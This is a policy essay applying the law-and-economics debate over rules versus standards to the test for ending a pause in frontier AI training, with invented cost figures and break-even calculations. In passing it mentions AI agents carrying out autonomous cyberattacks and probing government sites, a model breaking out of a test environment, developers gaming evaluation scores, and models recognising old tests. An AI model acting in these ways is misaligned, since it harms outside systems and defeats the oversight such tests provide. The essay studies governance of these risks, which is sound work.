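# Rules or standards for ending an AI pause: decision frequency, drafting costs and error costs

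## Rules, standards and the decision to end an AI pause

An AI pause is a halt to some or all training of the most capable artificial intelligence models. A company can pause its own training, and ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) covers one such case. A government could order a pause by law, and a group of states could agree on one by treaty. Unless the pause is permanent, some person or body must eventually decide when training may resume, and needs a test for making that decision.

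The test for ending an AI pause can be a rule or a standard. A rule's content is set before the decision comes up, so applying it mostly means checking facts. A standard is a general phrase, such as "adequate safeguards", and the decision-maker works out what it requires when the decision comes up. Lawyers have long argued over which is better. Economists of law have treated the choice as a question of cost since at least the 1970s, and they usually conclude that rules suit frequent decisions and standards suit rare ones.

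Ending an AI pause looks like a rare decision, a mistake could be catastrophic, and the evidence changes from month to month. The usual analysis of rules and standards mostly concerns more ordinary activities, such as driving and disposing of chemicals, so it is uncertain how far it applies here.

### Frontier training, compute and safety cases

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a study of how governments might regulate frontier AI, defines it as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. In training, computers produce a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it does better on a large body of examples or tasks.

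Training an advanced AI model takes an enormous amount of calculation, which people in the field call compute and often measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a 2023 US executive order set its threshold at 10²⁶. Compute is fairly easy to count, but Schuett and colleagues point out that it is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

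Dangerous-capability evaluations measure the risk more directly. They test whether a model can do specific harmful things, such as finding security holes in software or helping someone develop a biological weapon. A safety case is broader still. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated activity. A developer who wanted to resume training might argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, or that it could but the safeguards would prevent one. Evaluation results would normally be part of the evidence for either claim.

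### When the test gets its content

A motorway speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule. The driver can check it against the speedometer and the police can check it with a camera. The law could instead tell people to "drive at a reasonable speed", which is a standard. The driver would then have to guess what a court would think of 75 on a dry, empty road, and the court would make up its mind afterwards. (The pair comes from Schuett and colleagues, who call the open-ended kind a "principle".)

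A rule for ending an AI pause might let training resume when the model scores below 20% on a named test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. A standard might instead require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Both require careful thought about what makes training safe. Under the rule, that thinking happens early, when the drafters choose the test and justify the 20% threshold, while under the standard, most of it happens after a developer asks to restart.

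Much of the economic analysis of rules and standards goes back to Louis Kaplow of Harvard Law School. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (1997) distinguishes the two solely by when their content is set, which is in advance for a rule and at the point of judgement for a standard. A rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard might forbid releasing hazardous substances and leave a court to decide which substances are hazardous.

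Rules and standards differ in degree, since a law can contain a partial list, or some criteria and no list. A law is closer to a rule the more people know in advance about how it will be applied, whatever its wording. On Kaplow's account, a vague law is already close to a rule if everyone expects the court to rely on a particular government study of toxicity. Similarly, if an AI regulator's official test is "adequate safeguards", but every laboratory knows that the regulator looks at one institute's cyber evaluation and little else, the laboratories face a rule.

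A provision can also be worded as a rule and still leave much to judgment. Schuett and colleagues offer, as a possible rule, that developers must evaluate a frontier system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. This is more specific than their example of a principle, "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", but it doesn't specify which evaluations count or what result would stop a release. Those two questions are most of what a resumption test would have to cover.

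Restarting training also differs from speeding because a court judges the driver after the drive, while a decision to end a pause, like a licence, comes before the training it permits. Kaplow warns that for licences the distinction between setting the law's content early and setting it late "may be moot", because a definite ruling precedes the conduct either way. Some of the distinction survives, because a regulator can still set one test for a whole class of requests or consider the same question afresh each time. Companies will also spend the pause preparing. A published score gives them a target, while under a standard they have to predict what will persuade the decider.

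### Form and complexity

Kaplow thinks that whether a law is a rule or a standard is a separate question from how detailed it is, and that standards are subtler than rules only if the people applying the standards have nearly unlimited time and money. Tax codes are rules, yet they are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked what tax a person ought to pay. In an ordinary negligence suit over a modest sum, nobody commissions expert studies on every factor that the word "reasonable" could in principle include.

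Tests for ending a pause could fill all four combinations. The examples here are invented.

| | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Training resumes when the model scores below 20% on one cyberattack test | Training resumes when the model passes forty listed evaluations, with different limits for different sizes of model and levels of security |
| Standard | A panel holds a one-day hearing and decides whether training is safe | A panel spends four months on a safety case and commissions its own tests |

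A more detailed rule might answer the objection that a single score is too crude for such an important decision, since that objection is to the rule's simplicity. But finer distinctions take more work to write, follow and check. A standard allows more subtle decisions only if the decision-maker has the staff and time to apply it.

### What each form costs

Promulgation cost is the cost of researching, drafting and agreeing on a test before anyone uses it. For the cyberattack score, it would include building the evaluation, showing that low scores correspond to low danger, and getting companies or governments to accept the number. A phrase like "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" needs much less of this work, though agreeing on it can still take a while.

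Application cost is the cost of deciding one case, including the costs to those who must comply. Under the score, the developer runs the evaluation and the decider reads the result. Under the standard, the developer has to assemble a safety case without knowing exactly what will satisfy the decider, and the decider then has to examine it.

Kaplow (1992) compares these costs in *Rules Versus Standards*. Rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to interpret and apply. The cost of drafting a rule is incurred once, but the savings recur each time someone uses it, so the choice between a rule and a standard depends heavily on how often it will be used.

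Kaplow's example is waste disposal. Many small dry cleaners discard much the same fluids. It would be wasteful for each of them to research the effects on groundwater and for a court to repeat that research in every case, so the law should spell out the permitted methods. But if hardly anyone uses a chemical, drafters might write pages of rules for situations that never arise.

Frequency here means how often people rely on the test, which can be far more often than anyone makes a formal decision under it. Thousands of dry cleaners might follow a disposal rule without any of them going to court. However, a large number of one-off cases is a poor reason to write a rule. Negligence suits are common, for example, but many depend on facts that nobody could have foreseen.

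### Two ways to be wrong

A false restart means resuming training when it is not safe. A false hold means staying paused when it would be safe to resume.

Lawyers call a regulation over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulating and under-inclusive if it misses cases that do, according to the definitions given by Schuett and colleagues. During a pause, training is prohibited unless the test for ending the pause is met, so an over-inclusive prohibition produces false holds and an under-inclusive one produces false restarts.

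A prohibition based on the 20% score is under-inclusive if a model scores 12% because the evaluation does not cover a new method of attack at which the model excels, and training resumes when it should not. It is over-inclusive if another model scores 35% and training stays halted even though the developer's machines are isolated and secure enough to contain the model.

These labels swap if one describes the same test as a permission rather than a prohibition, because a permission that covers too much allows dangerous training. This often causes confusion, so it helps to think of the test as a prohibition.

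Schuett and colleagues consider rules often over- or under-inclusive and principles usually neither. This seems right about wording, because a general phrase can be interpreted to fit the case. But a panel applying a standard can ask the right question and still accept a bad safety case or reject a good one, leading to the same false restart or false hold that a badly fitting rule would produce.

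Another weakness of rules is that people can satisfy their wording without serving their purpose. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which the company's cars met emission limits under test conditions but exceeded them on the road. A developer has a similar temptation when a great deal of money depends on a score of 19%.

The burden of proof determines who must produce evidence and which outcome is the default, which matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. If training stays halted until the developer shows that it is safe, the developer bears the burden, and inconclusive evidence prolongs the pause. If the pause instead expires on a fixed date unless a regulator shows continuing danger, the pause ends when the evidence is inconclusive. Either arrangement can be combined with a rule or a standard.

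### The "Coordinated Pausing" proposal

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI set out one of the earlier detailed schemes for stopping and restarting frontier AI development. Others had already called for a general moratorium, but under this scheme development would stop only when a model failed an evaluation.

It has five steps. Someone evaluates frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and deploying similar models. Other developers learn of the failure and halt similar work. The developer then contains the model, finds out why it failed and puts safeguards in place, ideally with a third party overseeing the investigation. Finally, developers resume once they reach "certain safety thresholds".

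Alaga and Schuett describe a standard for ending a pause, although their term "thresholds" suggests a rule. They treat the thresholds for stopping and restarting as counterparts, and suggest that the bar for restarting might be higher, with a more demanding and more varied set of evaluations. But they set no level for either. They expect that the decision to resume will probably require a holistic assessment of each case, including social and organisational factors as well as technical ones, and that whoever makes it will likely need discretion. Leaving the form of the thresholds open was reasonable in 2023, because few evaluations of dangerous capabilities existed.

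### Who decides, and how many cases they see

Alaga and Schuett list several possible deciders: each developer for itself, the developers collectively, an outside auditor, or a regulator. If the pause is international, a treaty body could also decide. These deciders would face quite different numbers of decisions.

A company decides only when to end its own pauses, but it may still face that decision often. OpenAI paused development twice within three months in 2026, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. At a similar pace, a company would face the decision several times a year. A national regulator would deal with the pauses of every developer in its jurisdiction, and under a coordinated scheme, a single failed evaluation could lead all of them to pause and later ask to restart. A treaty body might make the fewest decisions. If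 states had jointly halted all frontier training, the body could lift the halt with one decision, or with a handful if it did so in stages.

These counts are rough, and they obscure the problem of one-off cases. A model breaking into a system during a cyber test and a finding that a model can help design a pathogen would both lead to a decision about resuming, but no single score would settle both decisions.

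Drafting a detailed test would probably cost the most for a treaty body, which would have the fewest decisions to make. A treaty needs the agreement of states that may not trust one another, while a company can write itself a rule in weeks. Alaga and Schuett note that voluntary pausing requires no contract and no new law, and that expectations often change faster than either.

Alaga and Schuett, however, expect developers to hesitate to give an auditor power over them if the auditor must make subjective judgements, because a pause could cost them millions or even billions of dollars in revenue. Rival states would presumably hesitate more. Parties who distrust each other too much to accept each other's discretion might accept a numerical threshold, even one they use only once.

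For frontier AI regulation in general, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles and becoming more rule-based over time. They reason that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They add that someone who doubts those assumptions might prefer more rules. Kaplow's case for standards rests on how rarely a decision is made, so it also favours a standard for ending an AI pause. But the cost of writing a rule, which is significant for dry-cleaning fluid, might be negligible compared with the harm from a catastrophic false restart. The choice would then depend on which kind of test leads to fewer grave mistakes. It is therefore an open question whether a rare decision with catastrophic stakes favours a standard, as the usual analysis suggests.

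## How often the decision is made and what a rule costs to write

The usual argument for a standard when decisions are rare is that rules have what the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, in *Regulation versus Litigation*, calls "heavy fixed costs." Whether this argument holds for an AI pause depends on what the fixed costs include and what counts as a use of the rule.

### Early work on the cost of precision

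In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), Posner and the economist Isaac Ehrlich treated the precision of a law as something lawmakers choose by weighing costs against benefits. On this view, lawmakers should keep adding detail until the next addition would cost more than it is worth.

Colin Diver, then a law professor at Boston University, built on their list of costs. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver 1983) groups the effects of precision under four headings: how well people comply, how often the rule covers the wrong cases, what the rule costs to make, and what it costs to apply. The cost of making a rule consists of finding out what it would do and then getting the people with a say in it to agree.

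Diver's main example is the retirement of airline pilots. A regulator could ground every pilot at 60, ground any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", or publish tables that combine factors such as age, flying hours, blood pressure and eyesight. Anyone can apply the age limit, but it grounds some safe pilots and may leave some dangerous ones flying. Although the phrase about unreasonable risk is short and sounds right, people will interpret it very differently. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but they would be hard to use.

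Diver also doubts that the age limit is as easy to administer as it looks. Arbitrary rules lead to requests for exceptions, and handling those requests takes many of the same resources as judging each pilot individually. The same would probably happen with a rule that training may resume when a model scores below 20% on a cyberattack test. A developer with billions of dollars at stake whose model scores 21% would ask for a waiver.

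There is a little evidence that agencies behave as the cost argument predicts. Diver compared how four US agencies set civil penalties and found that the one with the most cases, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, had the clearest penalty standard. The sample is small, and the agencies differ in more than caseload.

Diver expects agreement to be harder to reach when more people must agree and their values diverge further, so legislatures and multi-member commissions should tend towards open-ended wording, especially if a smaller group will fill in the details later. By that reasoning, states negotiating a pause would write "adequate safeguards" and leave a panel to decide what that means. They would then have to agree on who sits on the panel, which could be nearly as hard as agreeing on a numerical threshold.

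National regulators also have procedural work to do before they can adopt a rule. In the United States, criteria for certifying AI models would probably count as substantive rules, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), so an agency would normally have to publish them and take public comments before adopting them. The exceptions cover military affairs, foreign affairs and emergencies, and a pause that followed a dangerous incident might well qualify for one. In that case a rule would take less work to adopt, but the research behind it would take just as much.

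### The break-even number

Kaplow turned these observations into a fuller model in 1992. Its core is a comparison between the total cost of a rule and that of a standard. For *n* decisions:

Total cost = promulgation cost + *n* × application cost

The two totals are equal when the extra cost of drafting the rule equals the savings from applying it:

Break-even number = (promulgation cost of rule − promulgation cost of standard) ÷ (application cost of standard − application cost of rule)

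Above that number the rule is cheaper in total, and below it the standard is.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule for ending an AI pause costs $20 million to research, draft and agree on, while a standard costs $2 million. Each decision then costs $1 million under the rule and $7 million under the standard, which requires a safety case and a panel to examine it. The rule costs $18 million more to create but saves $6 million per decision, so it breaks even after three decisions.

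| Number of decisions | Rule ($ million) | Standard ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 9 |
| 3 | 23 | 23 |
| 10 | 30 | 72 |

Diver's point about waivers changes the result. If half of the developers ask for an exception and get a full hearing, the average cost of applying the rule rises from $1 million to $4 million. The rule then saves $3 million per decision, and the break-even number doubles to 6.

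*Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) uses the frequency argument to recommend rules for AI in general, on the grounds that AI is becoming a general-purpose technology found throughout ordinary life. The argument is reasonable for something like a robustness requirement, which thousands of products might have to meet, but it doesn't apply to ending a pause, which might be decided once or a few dozen times.

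None of these totals includes the cost of a wrong decision.

### Whether people learn the law before acting

So far the model counts only formal decisions. Kaplow's full analysis also covers the people subject to the law, and its results depend on whether they find out what the law requires before they act. Eric Posner (1997), a law professor and Richard Posner's son, restates the analysis plainly in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* by describing three situations.

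In the simplest case, nobody looks up the law, whether it is a rule or a standard. Drivers, for example, go at whatever speed seems sensible. Lawmakers then need to compare only the cost of writing the rule with the cost of enforcing the standard after each accident, multiplied by the number of accidents they expect. If accidents are rare and courts are good at judging them, a standard is cheaper.

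In another situation, people take legal advice whether the law is a rule or a standard. Advice about a rule is usually cheaper, because a lawyer can look up the answer in the statute book, whereas advice about a standard requires predicting what a court will do. The cost of a standard then includes the legal bills of everyone who takes advice, even those who, like the dry cleaners, never go to court.

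People might also look up a rule but not investigate a standard, because advice about the standard costs too much. They then spend less on advice under the standard but take worse precautions. A small firm might store a chemical badly because finding out what a court would consider safe costs more than the firm expects to gain from knowing. In that case, the main benefit of the rule is better behaviour.

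Real populations contain all three kinds of people, so the answer depends on how many there are of each. Frontier AI developers are almost certainly the kind that takes advice in any case, because they have legal and policy staff and a refused request could leave expensive computers idle for months. Smaller companies, or suppliers of security equipment that hope to sell to developers during a pause, might prepare to meet a published score but not a generally worded standard.

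### How precedent turns a standard into a rule

When a panel decides a case under a standard, it also works out part of what the standard means. Kaplow points out that if later panels follow its ruling, the standard becomes a rule for cases of that kind. The first decision takes as much work as before, but later ones take little.

This can make the standard cheaper than the rule in the example. Suppose ten developers ask to resume training and all ten cases are alike. The panel spends $7 million on the first case and $1 million on each of the other nine. With the $2 million for drafting, the standard costs $18 million, while the rule costs $30 million. The standard remains $12 million cheaper however many similar cases follow, because the panel's first decision in effect serves as a rule and costs less than drafting one in advance.

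Now suppose the ten cases fall into five different kinds, and a precedent for one kind is no help with the others. The panel has to investigate five times, and the standard costs $42 million. If the $20 million rule covers all five kinds, it is cheaper at $30 million. The break-even number is still 3, but it now refers to kinds of case and not to decisions. (A rule that has to cover many kinds of case would probably cost more than $20 million to draft, which helps the standard again.)

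A drawback of precedent in ordinary law is that people who act before the first ruling have no guidance. During a pause, the developer that asks first bears much of this burden. It has to guess what the panel wants and pay for a safety case that others can study, so developers might each wait for someone else to go first.

Precedents also have to be public and reasonably consistent. Eric Posner observes that courts tend to extract a rule when earlier cases use similar reasoning and reach similar results, and to apply a standard when those cases are sparse or conflict. Three or four decisions about restarting training might be too few to form a pattern. If the panel keeps its reasons secret because they describe how a model broke out of a test environment, other developers will learn only who was allowed to restart.

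The US government's recent decisions on model releases are frequent but may produce little usable precedent. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, reported in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria" (ARI, 2026). These decisions concern release, not training, but the costs work the same way. A developer can't learn much from another company's refusal without knowing the grounds for it, so each new case costs close to the full $7 million, and a rule pays for itself by the third case.

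### When there is only one decision

If there really is only one decision, precedent is irrelevant, and in the table the rule costs $21 million and the standard $9 million. Kaplow argues that rules save money by avoiding repeated investigations, but a single decision requires only one investigation, whether by the drafters or the panel. The number of investigations therefore doesn't explain why the rule in the example costs $12 million more.

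Of the panel's $7 million, $1 million goes to checking facts, which the rule also requires, and $6 million goes to working out what the test should require. If the drafters could do that same work for $6 million, the rule would cost $8 million to write, including the $2 million needed to agree on any text at all. Applying it would add $1 million, for a total of $9 million, the same as the standard. The remaining $12 million of the drafting budget must therefore pay for something that the panel doesn't have to do.

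Some of the work of drafting a rule could go into researching cases that never come up. Drafters who write a rule years before any pause don't know which model will cause it, what the model will have done, or what safeguards will exist. They have to cover many possibilities, and most of that work will be useless. A panel applying a standard investigates only the case in front of it. This is an advantage of the standard, but it shrinks once a pause has started. Drafters who begin work in the first month of a pause know what went wrong and which developers have stopped, so they can write the rule for roughly the case the panel would face.

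Reaching agreement could also add to the cost of writing a rule. Negotiators may accept a standard such as "adequate safeguards" in an afternoon but argue for months over whether a rule should set the limit at a score of 20% or 10%. The standard saves that money only if the panel can settle the question for less. A panel of five independent scientists might do so, but government delegates would probably repeat the negotiators' argument while developers waited for the result.

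The panel might also have to do all the work the drafters would have done. After a serious incident, it might not be willing to rely on a single safety case, and might instead commission new evaluations, compare several kinds of safeguard and consult every government affected. If that raised the cost of applying the standard from $7 million to $19 million, the standard would cost $21 million for one decision, the same as the rule, and the break-even number of decisions would fall from 3 to 1.

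The claim about one-off decisions also conflates two meanings of "rare": happening only once and possibly never happening. Kaplow was partly worried about drafting rules for things that may never happen, such as the disposal of a chemical that hardly anyone uses. Before a pause begins, a resumption test may also never be needed. If there is a 50% chance that it will be, the expected cost of the rule is $20.5 million and that of the standard is $5.5 million. Once a pause has begun, at least one decision is certain unless the pause is permanent, so the risk of wasted drafting is a much weaker reason to wait.

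For a one-off decision, then, the question is mostly when to investigate and who should do it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that the treaty set a fixed period for the limits, and that a new organisation, founded at the start of that period, specify the conditions under which AI development could safely go ahead. In Kaplow's terms, the states would sign a standard and the organisation would turn it into something closer to a rule before anyone had to apply it. The research would come late enough to use what people learn during the pause, but early enough for developers to prepare. States would also not have to agree on the conditions when they sign, although they would have to trust the organisation that writes them.

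Diver reaches a similar conclusion about licences. Policymakers tend to write vaguer tests for granting licences than for prohibiting conduct. Diver attributes this to the complexity of licensing questions, which simple rules fit badly, rather than to the rarity of the decisions. Licensing decisions are less frequent, but each one involves large sums, so Diver calls the comparison of transaction costs "indeterminate". If that is right, rarity by itself does little to justify a standard for ending a pause, and the case for one has to rest on accuracy.

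### Choices developers make in advance

Even if the formal decision is made only once, many people may have to work out what the test requires. During a pause, a developer has to choose which evaluations to build, whether to move its machines to an isolated data centre, how to record what its models do, and which safety research to fund. It may have to make some of these choices before the pause, because it can't later recreate records it didn't keep during training. Each choice depends on a guess about what the decider will accept.

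The $7 million in the example covers the safety case the developer eventually submits, but not these earlier choices. Suppose finding out what the test requires costs $0.2 million per choice under the rule and $1.2 million under the standard. With one formal decision and twenty such choices, the rule costs $25 million and the standard $33 million. The rule is cheaper when there are more than twelve choices.

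This count should include only the inquiries that a published rule would make unnecessary. A developer that pays for one good legal and technical opinion can use it for all of its choices, so counting twenty such choices as twenty inquiries would inflate the total. Ten developers who each commission their own opinion duplicate the work, unless they share the results, as they might through an industry body.

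Bad preparation may cost developers more than advice does. A developer that misreads a standard could spend a year building evidence that the panel doesn't want. If a rule would prevent more than $12 million of such waste, net of what developers spend on learning the rule, it is cheaper than the standard even if the decision is made only once. $12 million is small for companies that spend billions on computing.

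Kaplow argues that people's knowledge of the law matters less when a ruling concerns future conduct, as a licensing decision does, because the ruling itself controls what they may do. A developer that misunderstands the test can't resume training by mistake, the way a driver might speed after misunderstanding the limit. It can only prepare badly and lose time. Informing developers in advance therefore still helps, but less than in the ordinary case, where ignorance leads directly to harm.

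Some of the preparation will also be aimed at meeting the wording of the test rather than at improving safety, as Finke expects of companies with a financial interest in relaxing a limit. The $12 million comparison should include only the preparation that improves safety.

### How many decisions one pause contains

Ending even a single pause can take many decisions, because a pause can cover many developers, models and pieces of work. If five developers have each stopped training two models and a regulator decides on each model separately, there are ten decisions. The rule then costs $30 million and the standard $72 million, as in the table.

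Company policies can also produce different kinds of decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of developers' published safety policies, quotes two provisions from Meta's. Meta undertakes to stop development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. It also undertakes to pause if a model seems uniquely capable of enabling a threat scenario, while staff investigate whether other barriers would still prevent a catastrophe. Ending the stop depends on whether Meta can put its planned protective measures in place, while ending the pause depends on facts about the outside world, such as whether an attacker could obtain the materials for a weapon. Answering one question would help little with the other, so if Meta followed its own precedents, these would count as two kinds of case. With the figures used here, a standard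 would then still be $6 million cheaper than a rule covering both.

Developers can divide a pause even more finely. In 2026, OpenAI decided on restarts separately for each workload, meaning a training run or another job that occupies its computers. If one developer divides a restart into four workloads, it makes four decisions instead of one, which is above the break-even number of 3. A rule may still not be worth writing, because the four decisions share one company, one set of security controls and perhaps one model, so each needs much less investigation. If each decision costs $2.5 million under the standard, the total including drafting is $12 million. The rule, still at $1 million per use, costs $24 million including drafting. The break-even number rises from 3 to 12 because each decision now costs less under the standard.

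Splitting one decision into several therefore changes little unless each needs its own investigation. The number to use in Kaplow's formula is how many times someone would have to work out afresh what the test requires if there were no rule. Ten models built the same way might count as two or three decisions, while a single restart that twelve developers must each prepare for could count as many.

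Stages are harder to count. Finke imagines a treaty that caps the compute used in training. States would raise the cap gradually, so the agreement might never formally end. Finke calls a condition for raising the cap a relaxation condition, and a condition for ending the agreement a termination condition. Five increases would require five decisions. If one rule could govern all five, it would cost $25 million, compared with $37 million for the standard.

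A single rule is unlikely to work for all five stages. A score that shows a model is safe at one level of compute may show very little at ten times that level, where models may be able to do new things and recognise old tests. If the drafters had to write a new rule at full price for each increase, the five stages would cost $105 million. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that the cost of making rules makes it harder to adapt them when circumstances change quickly. The number of decisions matters only until the rule needs rewriting, so the useful figure is the number of decisions made under each version.

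A rule can still be cheap to revise if the drafters keep the same evaluation, reporting system and inspectors, and change only the limit. If each revision after the first version cost $3 million, five stages would cost $37 million under the rule, the same as under the standard.

### Where the numbers would come from

These calculations depend on costs that nobody knows, an objection Eric Posner raises to Kaplow's model in general. To choose between a rule and a standard, lawmakers need to know what the rule would cost to write, what the standard would cost to enforce, how people would behave under each, how much advice they would buy and how much harm would result. If lawmakers hold hearings and commission studies to find out, they will probably learn enough to write the rule itself, and might as well write it. If they commission only a narrow study of which form is cheaper, they first have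 to decide whether that study is worth its cost, which raises the same kind of question again and leads to what Posner calls an infinite regress.

The objection has some force for an AI pause. Estimating how much a panel would spend judging a safety case requires some idea of what a good safety case contains, and someone who knew that in detail could draft much of the rule. There would also be few past decisions to base the estimate on.

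But regulators can often estimate what an investigation will cost without knowing what it will find. A drug company can budget for a clinical trial before it knows whether the drug works. A regulator might reasonably guess that examining a safety case takes twenty specialists four months, without knowing whether the model will pass. Posner doesn't regard the regress as a decisive objection to economics either, and accepts that economic models can usefully draw attention to important factors even when nobody can measure them precisely.

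Posner also argues that lawmakers rarely make such calculations and mostly copy earlier law. Finke surveyed major arms-control and environmental agreements, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement, so drafters who copied them would produce a pause treaty with no rule for ending it. The lack of such criteria in earlier agreements might reflect a sensible judgement about costs, or it might only show that their drafters had the same models to copy.

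Rough guesses put the break-even number anywhere from less than one decision to sixteen, if a rule costs $10 million to $50 million to write, a standard costs $2 million, and the rule saves $3 million to $15 million per decision. A treaty body lifting a single global cap, a regulator dealing with five developers and a company restarting a dozen workloads would all fall within or near that range. The formula gives a clear answer only at the extremes. A regulator that expects to judge fifty similar requests under a rule that will last should write the rule, but negotiators should not pay for a detailed rule years before a pause that may never happen.

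## Writing the test early or late when the evidence is changing

Writing a rule too early can do more harm than writing one that nobody uses, which wastes only the drafting effort. The decider may still apply the early rule after it has stopped measuring the right thing. For example, a limit of 20% on a cyberattack test might be sensible when chosen but meaningless two years later, if the questions have leaked into the models' training data or the models have learned kinds of attack that the test leaves out. Waiting avoids this problem, but anyone who writes the test at the last moment will be under pressure from developers whose computers are sitting idle.

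### The value of waiting

Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2001), in *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*, treat passing a law as an investment, like building a factory. Lawmakers pay for drafting now for uncertain benefits later, and they can't get the money back if the law turns out to be useless. They can also usually delay the decision.

Making an irreversible investment that could be postponed means giving up the chance to decide later with better information. Economists call the value of that chance an option value, and the investment's expected benefits must exceed its costs by at least that much to justify going ahead now. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) derives a formula for this value and reports simulations in which it is significant. Lawmakers should therefore postpone a law whose expected benefits barely cover its drafting costs.

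Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, list the conditions that favour delay in the model of Parisi and colleagues: the drafting costs are sunk, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the law would be worth more later, and it would do little good in the short term. Before a pause, a test for ending one meets most of these conditions. Nobody needs the test yet, and the money spent drafting it is lost if the pause never comes. It is less clear that the legal environment is becoming more certain, since the evidence about AI changes quickly and is not obviously settling down. But the test only has to fit the facts on the day someone uses it, so drafters can gain from waiting even if the future never becomes clearer.

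Kaplow doubts that lawmakers learn much by waiting. Courts announce many precedents with little more information than they had at the start, and commissioning a study may be a better way to learn than waiting for a suitable case. If nobody funds research on evaluations in the first six months of a pause, the drafters will know little more in month six than in month one. Lawmakers can learn some things only once a law is in force, and Parisi and colleagues allow for this in an extension of their model. For example, a regulator that publishes a provisional test will see how developers try to get round it.

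Option value can also favour acting at once, if delay does permanent damage. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck 2001) gives an example in which a government can spend $2 billion to stop a pollutant. The expected benefits exceed the cost by $0.5 billion, so a conventional analysis would recommend acting now. But if the government waits ten years, it will learn whether the damage is mild or severe, and it can keep its money if the damage is mild. Waiting is worth $87 million more than acting now. Pindyck then halves the rate at which the pollutant breaks down, so that the damage lasts longer, and acting now is worth $162 million more than waiting. He credits the point about permanent damage to Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, among others, who made it in the 1970s. A 1994 textbook by Avinash Dixit and Pindyck covers the parallel theory for business investment.

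In an AI pause, the permanent harm would come from restarting, so this reasoning supports waiting to restart. It matters much less for when to write the test, because drafters can revise a bad draft and, while training stays halted, slow drafting mainly delays developers.

Drafters can also choose how much detail to write early. Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, treat the level of detail as a choice about how closely to guide judges. Obidzinski and Deffains (2006), in *Real Options Theory for Law Makers*, combine that choice with the choice of when to legislate. Lawmakers who fear that a law will become obsolete can either wait or write it less precisely, and the more precise the law, the more they gain by waiting. Drafters could therefore decide early to require that developers be able to shut down a training run from outside, which will probably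 still make sense in five years, and wait to set a score limit on a named test, because a figure such as 20% may not.

### Uses per version

The number of decisions that one version of a rule settles, or its uses per version, depends on how often decisions come up and how long the rule lasts:

Uses per version = decisions per year × useful life in years

Suppose the chance that a test still measures the right thing halves every 12 months. A test written 24 months before the decision then has a 25% chance of measuring the right thing when the decision comes. If the chance halves every 6 months, that falls to about 6%. On average, a test keeps measuring the right thing for 1.44 times the halving time, which is about 17 months in the slower case and 9 months in the faster one.

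| Decisions per year | Uses per version, 12-month half-life | Uses per version, 6-month half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 every 5 years | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 11.5 | 5.8 |

With the invented costs used earlier, a rule breaks even after three uses. A treaty body that decides once in five years falls far short of that. A regulator with two separate decisions a year falls just short if the rule ages at the slower rate, and well short at the faster one. A company that decides eight times a year should write the rule at either rate, unless its cases are so alike that its first decision settles the rest.

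These half-lives are also invented, although researchers have measured how quickly some AI benchmarks age. The calculation assumes that the drafters notice at once when a test stops working, but they might not notice until a dangerous model passes it.

A pause could make tests last longer. Tests go out of date largely because new models appear, and fewer would appear if every developer stopped training. The effect would be weaker if only one company paused, and researchers could still find new ways to get dangerous work out of existing models.

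Standards age too, because a panel's past decisions will become less useful as models change, even if the phrase "adequate safeguards" never needs rewriting. Kaplow mentions earlier economists who compared precedent to a stock of capital that depreciates. A panel relying on a three-year-old ruling about cyberattack tests would have much the same problem as one relying on a three-year-old rule.

### The case for committing early

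The argument for waiting assumes that the later decider will want what the earlier one wanted. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed why this may be false in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), and the official summary of their Nobel Prize (2004) calls this a problem of time consistency. A policy that was best when announced may no longer be best once people have acted on the announcement. A government that decides afresh each time will then abandon it, and people who foresee this will behave differently from the start.

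Flood control is one of their examples. A government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't protect any. But once the houses are there, building dams costs less than letting the houses flood, so the government builds them. People expect this and build the houses. Patents create a similar problem. Governments want inventors to count on having a patent, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if everyone could copy it. Both problems can arise even when the government is competent and honest.

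Similarly, a government might announce that training will stay halted until developers meet strict conditions, but developers might keep buying chips and signing electricity contracts anyway. By the time they ask to restart, each further month of the pause costs more than it did when the government made its promise, and a government that weighs the costs again may accept weaker evidence. Developers who expect this have less reason to work on safeguards. The patent example suggests that a promise to permit a restart could also fail. If a developer spends a year meeting the conditions and the government then decides to continue the pause, other developers will hesitate to make the same effort.

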